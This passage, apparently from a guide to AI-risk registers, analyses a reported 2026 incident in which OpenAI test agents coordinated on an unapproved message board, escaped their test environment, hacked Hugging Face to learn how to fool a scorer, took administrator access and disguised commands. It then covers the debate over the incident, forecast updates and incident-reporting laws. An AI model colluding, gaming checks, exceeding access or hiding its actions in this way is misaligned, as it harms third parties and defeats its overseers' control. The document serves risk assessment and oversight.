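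METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to 13. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer.

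| Step in a loss-of-control scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue a goal in a way nobody intended | Yes |
| They leave their test environment | Yes |
| They gain access or authority | Yes, including administrator access to parts of both companies' systems |
| They hide what they are doing | Partly. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained disguised commands, mostly small tests meant to fool the scorer |
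| They keep running despite efforts to stop them | No. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 and shut the models down over the following days |
| They cause society-level harm | No. They took login details, some internal data and four private collections of code |

OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
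- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to similar activity in one of the hacking tests. They decided that the test could continue.
- **July 5:** Staff found that agents had taken over a software service inside the company. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 19:** Another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

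The May activity came from training and other research runs, not from the hacking tests. Under the first two rules in the table of warning signs, OpenAI would have stopped those runs in May and paused the hacking tests on June 27. But such rules are easy to write now, and rules strict enough to catch this case might have interrupted many harmless runs. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Part of the problem was that the people who saw the messages and the people responsible for incidents understood the situation differently. On July 5 and 6, the leaders of incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

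There is little evidence that the defences ended the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. The break-in therefore looks more like evidence of danger than of working safeguards.

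### Why people disagree about it

The think tank's warning levels leave it unclear how serious the break-in was. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it also combined several of the seven behaviours with concealment and measurable harm, which suggests level 4. A register should make clear whether an event has to meet all of a warning sign's conditions or only one.

OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. In its later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. But OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the main model's training, so bad luck doesn't fully explain the break-in.

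Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Later agents might also hide their tracks better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

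Others blame OpenAI. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the company described its own control failure as proof of how powerful its models are. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the failure.

This criticism may be right. If a leading developer neglected basic precautions, its barriers were weaker than an estimator would have assumed, so the entry's likelihood should go up until someone has tested the repairs.

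The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the break-in as a lesson that came with little damage. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, although building a wider network of them took until about 2005. The comparison is a good argument for learning from the break-in, but an accident that does little damage can still show that the risk is high.

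Estimators can put numbers on these disagreements. If two people both start at 2.8 percent, one who thinks the break-in was 1.5 times as likely if the higher risk is correct moves to 3.5 percent, and one who thinks it was ten times as likely moves to 7.4 percent. They can then argue about which ratio is right.

The evidence is limited because OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* therefore rejected the word "independent". They also pointed out that the team had relied on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, and that one of these models had played down an agent's deception. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent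 root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

### When a forecast changes many entries

Some evidence affects most of the register at once. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said it now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Previously, even the member with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

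The main reason was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its study omits the specific evidence for this.

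The easiest way to handle such changes is to store the forecast once and have the entries refer to it. Suppose a loss-of-control catastrophe within two years is 6 percent likely if AI replaces human researchers in that time and 1 percent likely if it does not. If the chance of AI replacing them rises from 30 to 70 percent, the overall likelihood of the catastrophe rises from 2.5 to 4.5 percent. For an attack on utilities, with likelihoods of 3 and 2 percent, the same change raises the overall likelihood only from 2.3 to 2.7 percent. Faster progress also leaves less time for prevention, so owners should check whether slow measures, such as replacing old equipment, will still be ready in time.

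A register should not copy every new forecast. In April 2026, one member of the AI Futures Project moved their median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Automating coding is an earlier milestone than replacing researchers, so plotting the dates for both on one graph would exaggerate or hide the real changes. It would be reasonable to update the shared forecast twice a year, and sooner only if the change would move an entry to a different tier.

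### What reporting laws will reveal

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. A similar Illinois law will also take effect then, and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

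These laws should reveal the worst incidents, but many near misses will fall below their thresholds. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents disguised commands during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way on whether the July break-in qualifies.

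Klonick objects that most AI rules do not apply to models used only inside a company, which is where this incident began. California's law is a partial exception, since it requires large developers to regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the public will not see most of this information, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries each year.

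A proposed federal law, the AI Kill Switch Act, has similar gaps. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports of events such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a model sabotaging a shutdown, but only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company might argue that this exempts an attack that starts in a test, even if the attack reaches someone else's computers.

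Reporting deadlines don't help while a developer is unaware of an incident. The number of reports will probably jump in 2027 even if incidents don't become more common, because two more laws take effect and developers may report the same event to three states. Estimators should remove the duplicates and compare the count with how much work agents did and how much of it anyone monitored.

### Who should be able to revise an entry

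If the owner of a risk can change its likelihood estimate, they can easily look successful by lowering that estimate. It is better for the owner to control the planned measures and for named estimators to control the estimates. Anyone, including a developer's employees, should be able to submit evidence and ask for a review.

In an emergency, one estimator could raise a likelihood alone, but the change should expire after 30 days unless the others confirm it. Without that limit, unconfirmed increases would accumulate in the register. A developer should provide evidence about its own incident and correct factual errors, but should not decide how the incident affects the estimate.

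Governments also need to say who acts on a revision. In March 2026, the British minister Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control over AI. He described research programmes, including a fund of up to £27 million, but named no mechanism for coordination.

### Keeping old estimates

People who revise an estimate should keep the old one on record beside the new one, along with the date, their names and their reason. They should specify whether the reason is new evidence, a new definition, a new safeguard or a corrected mistake. For example, if a register lowers its threshold from six-day outages to three-day ones, the estimated likelihood rises even though the danger hasn't changed.

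*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) offers a good example. Its forecasters left the original scenario online and added a dated note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then checked the 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on numerical measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, and 75 percent when they averaged the individual predictions. Because the scoring method can change the result this much, estimators should choose it before they know the outcomes.

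The Brier score, a common method for scoring forecasts, squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If one estimator gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance, another gives it 0.2 percent, and nothing happens, they score 0.0004 and 0.000004. This difference is too small for one period without a catastrophe to show who was right.

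Forecasts of warning signs are much easier to score. Suppose the same two people put the chance that an agent will reach the internet without permission this year at 40 and 10 percent. If it happens, they score 0.36 and 0.81, where lower is better. A few dozen such forecasts would give some evidence about whose judgement to trust on the early steps, though a good record on those steps would not prove that anyone can estimate the chance of the catastrophe itself.

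The history can also show that estimators are reacting too slowly. If they have raised a number in nine of its last ten revisions, they are probably changing it too little each time and should consider making the next change larger.
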